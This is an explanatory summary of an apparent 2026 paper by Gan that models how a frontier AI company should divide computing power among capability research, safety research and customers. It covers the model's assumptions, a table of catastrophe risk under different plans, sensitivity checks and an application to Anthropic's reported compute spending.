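AI companies make both choices when they divide their computing power. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers a company that gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The scenario, also used in Gan's work on risk ceilings, has 18 months of rapid development and a 75% chance of losing control of AI. Gan asks whether extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from capability research.

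Both kinds of research have diminishing returns to computing power. The pace of capability research grows with the square root of its computing power, so halving its share cuts the pace to 71% of its previous level and delays the final model by about four months. Half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of safety research's share. Tripling that share therefore speeds up safety learning by only about 37%.

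A regulator chooses the shares of computing power that minimize the chance of catastrophe, subject to limits on how much service customers lose and how late any capability arrives. Taking computing power from capability research delays development, while taking it from customers does not. The delay gives safety researchers more time, but it prolongs exposure to dangerous models and postpones the better service that customers will get when development ends.

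The best source of computing power for extra safety research depends on what happens to the research computers after development ends. If customers can use them at once, customers will have 95% of all computing power and will lose a lot from any delay in reaching that point, so the extra safety research should come out of their present share. If customers can't use the freed computers, they lose little from delay, and some of the computing power should also come from capability research. The first case applies when customers' share after development ends is above 63.5%, and the second when it is below.

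The chance of catastrophe under the best plans that Gan found depends heavily on how much service customers can lose:

| Service lost, as a share of 18 months' service | Only customers give up computing power | Research may too, and customers can use freed computers | Research may too, and customers can't use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51% | 51% | 50% |
| 34.5% | 36% | 34% | 28% |
| 69.1% | 30% | 21% | 15% |

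With the smallest loss, timing matters more than whether capability research contributes, which makes almost no difference. A constant safety share of 14.8% lowers the risk from 75% to 58%, while the best schedule lowers it to 51% with the same loss to customers. That schedule devotes more than a third of computing power to safety research at first and returns to 5% about halfway to the final level of capability. Starting high works better because early knowledge protects people for the whole period, and because customers lose less when computers are scarce and models are weak.

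In growth models such as Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, people instead spend a larger share on safety as they get richer. Gan's result differs partly because Gan values customer services equally at every date and assumes that the danger ends when development does. Gan also assumes that safety learning depends on the share of computing power it receives, not the amount. The company's computing power keeps growing, so if safety researchers need large quantities of it, the case for starting early is weaker.

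These percentages depend on the guesses used to build the scenario. If the initial risk is 25% instead of 75%, the best customer-funded schedule lowers it to 14%, and the dividing line stays at 63.5%. The assumption that the danger ends when development ends matters far more. In a version where the danger continues, one of Gan's constant plans leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe.

The model also includes only one company and represents its rivals by a limit on delay. A regulator would have to distinguish safety research from capability research, which is difficult when the same work advances both. In Gan's tests of constant plans, not knowing whether safety research also speeds up capability raises the risk by up to 5.9 percentage points compared with the best choice made with that knowledge. When that possibility is excluded, not knowing how productive safety research is raises the risk by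 at most 0.15 points.

Where the computing power for extra safety research should come from also depends on how the company already divides it. If capability research uses more than about 64%, taking some of that causes so little delay that the company should take from research whatever customers can use later. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes that such a company should make room for extra safety research by slowing capability work. However, the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the share for research could be below 64%.
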